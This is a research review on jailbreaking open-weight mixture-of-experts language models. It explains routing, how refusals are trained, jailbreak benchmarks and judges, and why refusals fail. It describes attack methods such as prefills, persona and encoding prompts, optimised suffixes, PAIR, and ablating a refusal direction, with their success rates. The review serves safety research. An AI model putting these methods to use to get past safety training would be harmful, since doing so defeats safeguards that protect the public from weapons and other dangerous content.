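# Jailbreaks of large open-weight mixture-of-experts models and their transfer across model sizes and families

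## Mixture-of-experts chat models, refusals and how a jailbreak is counted

A jailbreak is an input or intervention that makes a safety-trained language model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse, such as one for instructions on making a nerve agent. Researchers and users have found jailbreaks for every generation of chat models. When a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can watch for attempts, close accounts and patch the weaknesses it finds. It can do little of this with an open-weight model, because anyone can download the trained parameters, run them on their own hardware and alter them, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

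Many of the largest open-weight models are mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, which use only a small part of their parameters for each token. This reduces the computation needed to run them, but it also raises a safety question that does not arise for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. If only a few sub-networks, called experts, process a given request, refusal may depend on only a few experts too, and someone who could disable those experts or route the request around them could make the model comply. *GateBreaker* (Wu, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) suggests that some harmful prompts might even reach experts that safety training barely affected. Testing these ideas requires some knowledge of how the sparse layers work and a careful definition of a successful jailbreak, because the measured success rate on the same model can be 5% or nearly 100% depending on how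 researchers count.

### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. A standard layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which transforms each token's vector separately. Each part adds its output to the vector it received, and this running total is called the "residual stream".

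An MoE model replaces the feed-forward network, in most or all of its layers, with many parallel ones. These are the experts. A small extra network, the router, decides which of them process a given token. It multiplies the token's vector x by a learned matrix to get one score sᵢ for each expert, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

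The layer keeps the k experts with the highest weights and skips the others entirely, which is where the saving in computation comes from. Each expert it keeps transforms x, and the layer adds up the results in proportion to the weights:

y = Σ wᵢ · fᵢ(x), summed over the k experts kept

Suppose a layer has four experts with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and keeps the top two (k = 2). The exponentials of the scores are about 7.39, 2.72, 1 and 0.37, so the softmax weights are about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The top two weights sum to 0.88, and many models rescale them to sum to one, which gives about 0.73 and 0.27. The output is then 0.73 times the first expert's result plus 0.27 times the second's. The equations in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) omit this rescaling, while Wu and colleagues describe a softmax that gives weight only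 to the selected experts.

Because only the k highest-scoring experts run, the layer's output can change abruptly when the scores change. If the third expert's score rose from 0 to just above 1, the third expert would run instead of the second. Anyone who can alter the scores can therefore choose which experts run.

The router chooses experts separately for every token in every MoE layer. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen team, has 48 layers and uses 8 of 128 experts in each. A 20-token request therefore involves 960 routing decisions, each selecting one of some 1.4 trillion possible sets of eight experts. "The expert that handles harmful requests" is at best shorthand for a statistical tendency. The word "expert" also implies more specialisation than the evidence supports. Marbut and colleagues cite work in which tokens from particular subjects or languages tended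 to go to particular experts, but they note that studies do not find such specialisation consistently.

### Total and active parameters

An MoE model's size can be measured by its total parameters, which are all those it stores, or its active parameters, which are those it uses for one token. Qwen's model card for the base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B lists 30.5 billion total and 3.3 billion active parameters, and the model's name includes both figures in rounded form. The active share is 11%, higher than the 6% of experts the router selects, because attention and the other common parts of the network run for every token.

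Much larger models use the same design. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. K3's model card lists 2.8 trillion total and 104 billion active parameters. The company's previous generation, described in the Kimi Team's *Kimi K2* (2025), had 1 trillion total and 32 billion active. Two other Chinese models, Meituan's LongCat-2.0 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, have 1.6 trillion total parameters each, according to Prothom Alo's *China's Moonshot unveils world's largest open AI model*.

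| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share | Routed experts per token | Shared experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.5 billion | 3.3 billion | 11% | 8 of 128 | none |
| Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B | 35 billion | about 3 billion | about 9% | 8 of 256 | 1 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235 billion | 22 billion | 9% | 8 of 128 | none |
| A.X K2 | 688 billion | 33 billion | 5% | 8 of 256 | 1 |
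| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 4% | 16 of 896 | 2 |

A model's total parameters determine how much memory it needs, and its active parameters determine roughly how much arithmetic each token requires. Developers can set the two counts almost independently. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a model from a South Korean government programme, describes increasing the number of routed experts from 192 to 256, which raised total capacity but left the active count at 33 billion.

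The last column of the table concerns shared experts, which process every token whatever the router's scores. Wu and colleagues write that shared experts can help stabilise training and preserve general-purpose abilities. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) records that Qwen3 dropped the shared experts of the previous generation, but *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B as having one. Having a shared expert could matter for jailbreaks, because an attacker who changes only the routing leaves it running, along with any part of the refusal behaviour that sits there.

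It is not settled whether total or active parameters better represent an MoE model's "real" size. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* finds that Qwen3's MoE base models perform about as well as its dense ones trained on the same data, with a fifth of the active parameters. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, finds that an MoE model with 36 billion total and 4 billion active parameters scores within a few points of a 32-billion-parameter dense model on every benchmark. Both results suggest that active parameters alone understate what an MoE model can do. A claim that larger models resist jailbreaks better or worse therefore needs to specify whether size refers to total or active parameters.

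### How refusals get into the weights, and why filters stay behind

Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a very large body of text, 36 trillion tokens in the case of Qwen3. This objective rewards plausible continuations on any subject, so the model also learns to describe harmful procedures, as Wu and colleagues point out. Post-training, which includes safety training, then turns the model into a chat assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on example conversations, some of which pair a harmful request with a refusal. Preference optimisation uses pairs of responses to the same request and shifts probability towards the preferred one. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, describe safety training as one or both of these methods and add that it is closely tied to the chat template,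 the fixed markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's.

Refusals of this kind take little training to add. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a dense model from Meta, on 8,790 examples to refuse primary-school arithmetic problems, and it then refused 95.5% of them. The 8-billion-parameter version, after similar training, scored as well as before on questions about social science and the humanities. A further round of fine-tuning on ordinary questions and answers restored most of the arithmetic ability, so the refusal training had not erased it. Real safety training is broader and more careful, but the experiment is consistent with Wu and colleagues' view that post-training adds local adjustments on top of an ability and leaves the ability in place.

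A company that serves a model through its own website or API can add one classifier to screen the user's message before the model receives it and another to check the response before the user sees it. These filters are separate from the weights, and a developer who released them alongside the weights could not make anyone use them. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, conclude that open-weight models have to rely mainly on defences learned in training. A company hosting an open-weight model can still add its own filters. The same weights may therefore be well protected on one service and unprotected on someone's own machine, so testing one reveals little about the other.

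### What an attacker can control

Attacks differ in how much of the system they need to touch. In rising order of access, an attacker may control:

1. The user message. Anyone with an account has this much.

2. The system prompt, which holds the operator's instructions and comes before the user's message. A business that builds a product on a hosted model usually writes it. The visitors to that product usually do not.

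3. The start of the response. A model writes one token at a time, and each new token depends on everything before it, including the model's own earlier tokens. Someone who runs the model can write the first k tokens of the response, a prefill, and have the model carry on from there. In the notation of Struppek and colleagues, the model then draws token k+1 from P(· | x, ŷ₁…ŷₖ), where x is the request and the ŷ's are the attacker's tokens.

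4. The internal activations, meaning the vectors that pass through the network while it runs. In an MoE model these include the router's scores and the output of each expert. Wu and colleagues assume an attacker at this level, who either hosts the model or has broken into the server that does, and who changes activations during a run without retraining anything.

5. The weights, which the attacker can retrain or edit for good.

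Researchers often reduce this list to two classes. Marbut and colleagues define black-box attacks as those that work without access to the weights or the residual stream, and white-box attacks as those that need it. A prefill attack needs neither, so it counts as black-box, but the user must be able to write the start of the response, which is always possible when running a model locally but blocked by many hosted services.

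A download gives an attacker all five levels at once. Attacks through the user message still matter for open-weight models, partly because large models are expensive to run. At about four bits per parameter, Kimi K3's weights alone take up roughly 1.4 terabytes, far more than a home computer can handle. Many people will only use such a model through a hosting company. Researchers face the same expense. Marbut and colleagues studied activations in GPT-OSS 20B, Mixtral 8x7B and OLMoE 1B-7B, all a small fraction of Kimi K3's size. An attacker can also develop a prompt on a small open-weight model, with full access, and then try it on a larger or closed one.

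### Test requests

Researchers usually measure a jailbreak by its attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests for which it produces a response that a judge rates as harmful. Interpreting an ASR requires knowing how they chose the requests and what they counted as a success.

Early sets of test requests were poor. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found that 24 of the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a popular set, asked for bomb-making instructions. Other sets contained questions that no model could answer or that models answered without any attack. Their replacement, StrongREJECT, has 313 prompts in six categories: illegal goods and services, non-violent crimes, hate and discrimination, disinformation, violence, and sexual content. The team checked that then-current models from the major developers refused every prompt. They also included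 only questions that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, so that graders could check the responses and publishing one would release no new information.

Hollinsworth, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) argue in *ClearHarm* that this still leaves too much grey area. Developers may reasonably draw different lines around sexual content or graphic violence, and many requests are dual-use. For example, one StrongREJECT prompt asks for a program that posts hate speech automatically. An attacker could get nearly as far by asking for a program that posts messages automatically, which any developer would accept. An attack that rephrases requests will therefore look powerful on such prompts even if it has defeated no safeguard. ClearHarm consists of 179 requests about biological, chemical, nuclear, conventional and cyber weapons, all meant to be useful only for attack. Anthropic's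 Claude 3.7 Sonnet proposed both the categories and the examples. In the team's internal tests, many jailbreaks that looked very effective on older prompt sets extracted much less from models on this one.

StrongREJECT's questions are easy to grade because their answers are easy to find. ClearHarm's requests are the ones people worry about, but a grader would need expertise to tell a working answer from a fluent wrong one. Both sets are small. At a measured rate of 50%, sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of about seven points either way for ClearHarm's 179 requests and between five and six for StrongREJECT's 313, so small differences between two attacks or two models mean little.

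### Judges and thresholds

The crudest judge is a text search for stock refusal phrases, which counts an attack as a success if the response contains none of them. This can count useless responses as successes. One paper reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 for requests translated into Scots Gaelic, and included a truncated response in which the model seemed to start giving bomb-making instructions. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, the model did not refuse, but its full responses were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

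Their own judge gives a language model the original request and the response, and asks for a yes-or-no verdict on refusal and two ratings from 1 to 5, for how specific and how convincing the response is. After rescaling the ratings to run from 0 to 1, the score is:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Refusals and responses with no specific or convincing content score zero. The judge was tested on responses from four models under 17 jailbreak methods. One of the models was Dolphin, a version of the MoE model Mixtral 8x7B with refusals trained out. Five paid raters scored the responses for harmfulness, and the median of their scores was treated as the correct score for each of 1,361 responses. The table compares several automated judges with those human scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

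| Judge | Average error (judge minus human) | Agreement on the ranking of attacks (1 = perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| Language model asked whether the response refused | +0.35 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4 Judge, a harmfulness scale | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| OpenAI's moderation filter | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench, a trained classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT's scoring rubric | +0.01 | 0.85 |

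A search for refusal phrases overstated harm by almost half the scale, and the attack methods it rated highest tended to be those that humans rated low. Souly and colleagues were testing their own judge, StrongREJECT, but HarmBench, which a different team built, did nearly as well, so the case against counting non-refusals as jailbreaks does not depend on StrongREJECT alone. The StrongREJECT rubric was the best judge, but it was still off by 0.2 on average on responses to which humans gave some credit.

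Broken output matters especially in experiments that alter a model's internals, because a clumsy intervention can make the model produce gibberish, which contains no refusal phrases. Marbut and colleagues give their judge a separate "non-response" class for incoherent text and for responses that neither refuse nor address the request. Their judge agreed with six human raters on 85% of a sample of 750 responses. When it classified the same responses again, it gave the same label 96 to 100% of the time, so repeating the measurement would not remove most of its disagreement with people.

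When a judge gives graded scores, researchers must choose the score at which a response counts as a successful jailbreak. Angell and colleagues, who use the StrongREJECT judge, set the threshold at 0.5. Struppek and colleagues use different judges and set it at 0.8. A response that a StrongREJECT judge rated 4 out of 5 for specificity and 3 for conviction would score 0.625, which is a success at the 0.5 threshold but not at 0.8. Struppek and colleagues also have two judge models assess each response, and in their main figures they count a success only if both judges find the response sufficiently harmful.

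### Repeated attempts

Language models usually choose each token with some randomness, so a model can refuse a request on one try and answer it on the next. Angell and colleagues sample ten responses to every prompt and record the mean and highest scores. If one response is fully harmful and the other nine are refusals, the mean is 0.1 and the maximum is 1. An attacker can expect the mean score from a single try and the maximum from repeated tries.

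Repeating a request makes an attacker much more likely to get a harmful response. Suppose a model gives a harmful response to a request 5% of the time, and each try is independent. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, in five tries and 1 − 0.95¹¹⁵, or about 99.7%, in 115 tries.

The number 115 comes from Struppek and colleagues, who test 23 kinds of prefill in five variants each. They report how many requests at least one of the 115 variants succeeds on, and separately the success rate of the best single kind of prefill with its five variants. As a control, they also send each request 115 times with no prefill. This control is essential because repetition alone led an updated version of DeepSeek-R1 to give harmful responses to 83% of the requests. Comparing 115 attacks with one plain request would credit the attacks with much of the success that repetition achieves alone.

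The 99.7% figure assumes that every request has the same 5% chance of success, but real requests differ. A model might always answer one request in twenty and never answer the rest. Its average per try would also be 5%, but it would still be 5% after 115 tries. A 5% average from single tries is therefore compatible with anything from 5% to 99.7% after 115 tries, and only actual repetition can show which. Repetition also magnifies the judge's mistakes, which is a good reason to require two judges to agree. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of harmless responses, independently each time, it would find at least one "success" among 115 harmless responses for more than two thirds of the requests.

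### The jailbreak tax

A judge that scores how specific and convincing a response is can still give confident nonsense a high score. Nikolić and colleagues avoid this problem by testing jailbreaks on questions with known answers. They made models refuse questions about biology or mathematics, using a system prompt for some and fine-tuning for others, and then tried to elicit answers with eight published jailbreaks. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model, they relied on the model's existing safety training and reworded arithmetic problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking. The model refused 93% of these. A second rewording, about unicorns and magic potions, controlled for the strangeness of the text.

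They call the loss of accuracy the jailbreak tax:

jailbreak tax = (baseline accuracy − accuracy under attack) / baseline accuracy

Accuracy under attack covers only questions where the attack got past the refusal, so the jailbreak tax is separate from the success rate. A tax of zero means the attacker gets the model's full ability, and a tax of one means every answer is wrong.

The size of the tax depends heavily on the attack. Llama 3.1 70B normally solves 93.9% of the arithmetic problems. Under PAIR, an attack in which a second model keeps rewriting the prompt until the target complies, it lost up to 91% of that accuracy, which leaves roughly 8% of answers correct. Showing the model many example dialogues in which an assistant complies reduced accuracy only slightly, as did fine-tuning the refusals away. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, PAIR and a related attack got past the refusal more than 99%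 of the time and lowered accuracy by up to 26%. Success rate and tax showed no clear relation, so neither can be used to estimate the other. An attack that always gets through but leaves 8% of answers correct yields fewer correct answers than one that gets through a fifth of the time without lowering accuracy.

Souly and colleagues had earlier also found that jailbreaks lower a model's abilities, but tests on AgentHarm, a benchmark of multi-step tasks, showed little loss. As Nikolić and colleagues note, the AgentHarm tests used only one jailbreak method, and the differences they found between methods may well explain the disagreement.

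The tax gives open-weight models only weak protection. It is highest for some of the attacks that reword the request, which are the only kind available to someone who controls just the user message. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model instead, and in these tests fine-tuning was among the methods that reduced accuracy least. Model size made little difference, as the tax was similarly high for most attacks on Llama 3.1 at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Harder mathematics did not consistently raise it. However, all three Llama models are dense. An attack that disables experts removes part of the network used to produce the answer, so its effect on accuracy has to be measured on MoE models themselves.

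## Explanations of why refusals fail, and the kinds of attack they account for

Research on jailbreaks offers three main explanations of why refusals fail: conflicts and gaps in training, safety training that affects only the start of a response, and the simple form that refusal takes inside the network. These explanations describe the same failures at different levels, so all three can be true. Researchers developed them on dense or closed models, and none involves experts or routers.

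### Conflicts and gaps in training

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traces jailbreaks to two weaknesses in how developers train models. The first, "competing objectives", arises because developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. For example, if a harmless-looking instruction forbids the usual wording of a refusal, the model must either disobey the instruction or answer the request. The second, "mismatched generalisation", arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training. A model may have learned to read encoded requests without having seen an example of refusing one.

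To test the idea of competing objectives, Wei and colleagues changed one detail of an attack at a time and tried each version on GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests. An attack that dictated an eager opening for the response succeeded on 22% of requests, but on 6% when they replaced the opening with a neutral greeting. An attack that forbade typical refusal phrases succeeded on 25%, and on none when they reversed the rules. With so few requests, the first difference, seven successes against two, could be chance, but the second, eight against none, is less likely to be.

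Their main evidence for mismatched generalisation came from Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits. GPT-4 gave harmful responses to 34% of requests encoded this way. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a less capable model, did so for only 3%, mostly because it could not understand the text. GPT-4's greater ability therefore made it more vulnerable to this attack. Wei and colleagues could not inspect either model's weights or safety training data, so their claim that the training had missed encoded requests was an inference.

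Later results support the view that safety training covers some kinds of input and misses others. Anthropic's Claude v1.3 already resisted every role-play attack in the 2023 tests, but for each of the 32 requests, at least one other attack worked. Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, found a similar pattern in gpt-oss-20b, an MoE model from OpenAI. They ran 70 known jailbreaks on 15 open-weight models. One prompt worked on 73% of requests on average across the models, but on only 6% with gpt-oss-20b. An algorithm that learned from trial requests which of the 70 to use succeeded on 49% with the same model. OpenAI's training had evidently blocked the obvious prompts but not some less obvious ones. The requests were fairly easy to get answered, since the 15 models answered 44% of them on average with no jailbreak.

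The two weaknesses remain a common starting point. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) refines them in terms of which domains of language each stage of training covered. For most models, nobody outside the developer can determine that coverage, because open weights seldom come with the safety training data.

### Safety training that stops after the first few tokens

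Refusals tend to open with stock phrases. When Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a dense model from Meta, 96% of its responses began with one of two such phrases. They argue that safety training mainly teaches a model to produce these openings and changes little of what follows. The probability of a harmful response is a product of two factors:

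P(harmful response) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful remainder, given that opening)

Training can make harmful responses rare just by making their openings unlikely. Suppose it reduces the chance of a harmful opening to 0.001 but leaves the chance of continuing harmfully after that opening at 0.9. The model then gives a harmful response about once in 1,100 tries and looks safe in testing. An attacker who supplies the opening as a prefill succeeds 90% of the time.

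Ordinary training does little to teach a model more than this. People who write example conversations do not write responses that start helping with a bomb and then refuse. Once a model reliably opens with a refusal, its sampled responses contain almost no harmful openings for preference training to penalise.

Qi and colleagues found that even models with no safety training behave much more safely if their responses start with a refusal. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful responses to 69% of requests, but to between 2% and 16% when the researchers started its response with a refusal phrase. The token predictions of base and safety-trained models on harmful responses differed far more for the first few tokens than for later ones. Fine-tuning on harmful examples changed those early predictions most, and six training steps raised the attack success rate on the chat model from 1.5% to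 87.9%.

The best evidence that shallow training causes the weakness comes from an attempt to deepen the training. Qi and colleagues trained the chat model on 256 artificial examples in which a response begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. The success rate of a five-token prefill fell from 42% to 3%. On one set of requests, the success rate of attacks that only vary the random sampling of tokens fell from 84% to 1%. On another set, the rate for optimised suffixes, strings that a program searches for and adds to the request, fell from 66% to 19%. Suffixes still succeeded 19% of the time, which suggests that they do more than get the model past its opening words.

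The original experiments covered only Llama 2 and Gemma models with about 7 billion parameters, but later work supports the main point. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) introduces staged safety training and compares it with standard preference optimisation on three models. Staged training suppressed harmful text about three times as strongly overall, with a similar gain between the 20th and 100th tokens, and made the models more resistant to prefills. Shallow safety training therefore results from how developers usually train models, and they can change it.

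Other studies find that a model can still detect harm after it has begun to comply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that inserting the opening markers of an assistant's turn partway through a harmful response exposes a strong internal signal of harm, which becomes clearer as the response goes on. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) looked for the point at which this detection fails to produce a refusal. The experiments mainly used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small dense model, with a prefill that made it comply almost every time. Strengthening the harm signal during the first half of a short response restored refusals in 42% of cases, compared with only 6% when the signal was strengthened during the second half, at twice the strength.

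Kwon then tested a base model, which has no safety training for a prefill to bypass. When he blocked the early response tokens from attending to the prefill, the rate of harmful continuations fell from 64% to 25%, while blocking an equal amount of attention elsewhere left it at 64%. The prefill seems to work mostly through ordinary next-token prediction. This connects the shallow-training account with competing objectives, because the training that makes a model continue text coherently also makes it continue a harmful opening. These are one researcher's results on small models, although he found the same effect in a 7-billion-parameter base model.

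### A direction in the activations

The most concrete explanation locates refusal inside the network. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on harmful and harmless requests and averaged the residual-stream vectors for each group. The difference between the two averages gives a candidate "refusal direction", r. If r̂ is that vector scaled to length one, the following operation removes it from an activation x:

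x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

The term x · r̂ measures how far x points along the direction r̂. If x = (3, 4) and r̂ = (1, 0), x · r̂ is 3, and removing the component along r̂ leaves (0, 4). The part of x at right angles to r̂ stays the same.

The team found such a direction in each of 13 dense chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing it throughout the network made models comply with harmful requests they had refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous. Editing the weights so the network could no longer write to the direction had the same effect as removing it during a run, and hardly changed most benchmark scores.

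The edit disabled refusal more completely in some model families than in others. On Qwen 72B, the success rate was about 78% with or without the default system prompt. On Llama-2 70B, it was 63% without the system prompt and 4% with it. The system prompt offers little protection, since someone running an open-weight model can leave it out, but the difference suggests that more than one process in Llama 2 can lead to a refusal.

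Two later studies show that refusal involves more than a single direction, although an attacker can still bypass many refusals of harmful requests by changing just one. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of taking a difference of averages. They found several directions that control refusal independently of each other, as well as cones of directions, in which any mixture of a few basis directions with non-negative weights also controls refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed directions for 11 groups of prompts, including hate speech, requests beyond a model's abilities and questions too vague to answer. The directions differed clearly, yet strengthening any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless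 requests in nearly the same proportion. Removing the safety direction still left refusal rates of roughly 30 to 50% on prompts unrelated to safety.

A more important correction is that recognising harm and deciding to refuse are separate. Zhao and colleagues, as described in *Minionese* (2026), found a harmfulness direction at the end of the user's instruction and a separate refusal direction at the template tokens that follow. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used this distinction to compare three attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, with similar results on Qwen2.5-7B. A persona attack suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal in place. PAIR's rewritten prompts did the reverse, and a request disguised as computer code suppressed both. Under the persona and PAIR attacks, both signals returned strongly during the response, but too late to stop the model.

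The PAIR result fits poorly with the single-direction account, because the refusal signal was active before the response began and the model complied anyway. Chua and colleagues took these measurements in the later layers, and an earlier layer may matter more for the decision. But other studies also find that internal signals predict success imperfectly. *JailbreakLens* (2024) reports that every type of attack it tested weakened the components that promote refusal, though to different degrees. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024), successful jailbreaks lowered the harm signal in most models, but the attack types that lowered it most were not the ones that succeeded most often.

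### Matching attacks to explanations

The table sorts the main families of attack by the access they need and the explanation that fits them best. Real attacks often mix families. Wei and colleagues' best combination of techniques succeeded on 94% of their requests to GPT-4. Of the simpler techniques they tested, including the ones they combined, a popular persona prompt succeeded on 75% and no other exceeded 53%.

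| Family | Access needed | Best-fitting explanation | Dependence on sparse design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personas and fiction | User message | Competing objectives | None |
| Claimed authority | User message | Competing objectives | None |
| Encodings and rare languages | User message | Mismatched generalisation | Possible, if unusual text reaches experts that safety training barely changed |
| Optimised suffixes | Weights of the target or a surrogate for the search, then the user message | Shallow training and a suppressed refusal direction | None needed, though routing could affect the search |
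| Prompts refined by another model | User message and repeated attempts | Mismatched generalisation, with weaker recognition of harm | None |
| Gradual multi-turn pressure | Several messages in one conversation | Competing objectives, largely untested | None |
| Prefills | Start of the response | Shallow training | None |

Persona prompts ask the model to speak as a character without restrictions, while fictional prompts place the request in a story or a hypothetical case. Chua and colleagues' persona result fits the competing-objectives explanation well, since the model recognized the harm but followed the instruction anyway. Developers can train against famous personas more easily than against fiction in general, and *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (Niloy and Rahaman, 2026) reports results consistent with this. Across seven dense models, the judge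 found harmful content in 14% of responses to persona prompts and 53% of responses to fictional and hypothetical ones. The judge was one of the seven models, and it counted partial and heavily hedged answers as harmful. A preliminary human check found much lower rates, so the ranking of the two prompt types is more useful than the percentages.

Claims of authority give the model a professional reason to help, for instance by presenting the request as a security specialist's work. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) included such a claim in attacks on gpt-oss-20b. Another framing succeeded in one of seven harm categories on its own, and in two when the claim of authority was added. A different pair of framings succeeded in five categories, and adding the claim did not increase that number. The paper attributes the success of combinations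 to an overloaded safety process but does not measure overload. Its headline rate of 71.4% is five categories out of seven, so readers can infer little from it about how many of the 70 test prompts succeeded.

Encoded requests are the clearest case of mismatched generalisation. Chua and colleagues' code attack also fits this explanation, because the model showed little sign of recognising harm or preparing to refuse. Rare languages work similarly, and *TERM* (2026) attributes their effect to uneven safety training across languages. Expert attackers still disguise their requests. Of 28 attacks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026), most of them from experienced testers working against deployed safeguards, 19 use ciphers. But encoding a request can garble the answer. Niloy and Rahaman's judge counted 62% of responses to obfuscated requests as harmful but rated only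 7% as clearly harmful.

This is also the family of attacks in which sparse design could plausibly matter. If unusual text reaches experts that safety training barely affected, as *GateBreaker* suggests some harmful prompts might, mismatched generalisation would be located in those experts. Comparing which experts process the same request in plain and encoded form would test this directly. A high success rate alone would not show it, because dense models also fail on encoded requests.

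Optimised suffixes usually look like gibberish. A search program finds them using the model's gradients, which indicate how small changes to the input would alter the output. Most such programs try to make an agreeable opening more likely, which explains why deeper safety training weakened these attacks. Arditi and colleagues examined a single suffix on a 1.8-billion-parameter model and found that it also suppressed the refusal direction, by drawing the attention of important components away from the harmful instruction and onto the suffix. An MoE model's abrupt switches between experts might complicate the search. In *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025), a gradient-based attack on 40 dense and MoE models of up to 32 billion parameters broke most of them in fewer than 30 rounds. The number of rounds was not limited, and the result combines dense and MoE models, so the MoE models may still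 have taken longer.

When another model writes and refines the prompt, the attacker needs no access to the target's internals. *Prefill-Based Jailbreak* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested two such methods on DeepSeek V3, a large MoE model. PAIR succeeded on 46% of requests, and a method that combines rewriting with invented scenarios succeeded on 82%. The same methods reached 51% and 90% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but 12% and 38% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models differ too much in safety training and filtering for the comparison to show any effect of sparse design. A less worrying explanation for the weak harm signal that PAIR prompts produce is also possible, because rewriting may make the request itself less harmful. That would fit the large loss of accuracy that Nikolić and colleagues measured under PAIR.

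Gradual multi-turn attacks begin with harmless questions and move towards the harmful one, so that no single message stands out. Shida and colleagues cite success rates above 70% from earlier work. One possible explanation is that the model's own earlier answers become part of the text it continues, much like a slow prefill. Another is that safety training may contain few such conversations. Both are plausible, but there is little evidence for either, and most large comparisons, including that of Shukla and colleagues, use single messages. The closest result for an MoE model is Shida and colleagues' report that gpt-oss-20b was vulnerable in 98.8% of tests in which they inserted harmful tool calls into a legitimate task already under way. They give too little detail to show how much the earlier context contributed.

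Prefills fit the shallow-training account almost by definition, because they supply the opening words of the response, on which refusals depend under that account. On DeepSeek V3, Li and colleagues succeeded on 57% of requests with one fixed prefill and on more than 99% when a second model refined it. In 2025, the hosted services of DeepSeek and Anthropic let users write the start of a response, while OpenAI's models after GPT-3.5 Turbo did not.

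### What to expect for transfer and size

If competing objectives cause a jailbreak, it should also work on other models trained in a similar way. Additional parameters alone should not make a model more resistant, because a larger model still has to trade instruction-following against refusal. But developers can train against a particular prompt, as the 6% result on gpt-oss-20b illustrates, so a technique can transfer broadly even if its best-known wording transfers poorly.

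Mismatched generalisation suggests that larger models could be more vulnerable to encoded requests. An encoding that a small model can read should usually work on a larger model in the same family, while one that only the larger model can read will fail on the smaller. This difference would disappear once every model in the family reads the encoding equally well. A larger model might also generalise better from its safety examples, which would make it less vulnerable. Wei and colleagues' comparison of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 cannot show which effect is larger, because the two models differed in training as well as ability. That would require comparing models of several sizes with the same safety training.

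On the shallow-training account, prefills should transfer easily because they rely on ordinary text continuation and need little tuning to a particular model. Size should matter less than whether the developer trained the model to recover from a bad start. If a large model resists prefills better than a small one, the first explanation to rule out is a difference in training.

The procedure for finding a refusal direction transfers between models, but the direction does not, because the coordinates of one network do not correspond to those of another. Among the models Arditi and colleagues tested, the edit that removes the direction did not become steadily less effective with size. Without a system prompt, it succeeded on 80%, 61% and 63% of requests for Llama 2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and on 75%, 75% and 79% for Qwen at 7, 14 and 72 billion. Prompts that suppress the direction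 should transfer best between models that represent requests in similar ways. This is close to Angell and colleagues' view that jailbreaks exploit shared flaws in representation as well as gaps in safety training.

None of these accounts specifies whether total or active parameters should count as an MoE model's size. They also don't imply that sparse models refuse less reliably than dense ones, unless safety training concentrates its changes in a few experts. If it does, switching off those experts should remove refusals while leaving most other abilities intact, and switching off the same number of randomly chosen experts should not have the same effect.

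## Experiments that switch off or redirect experts

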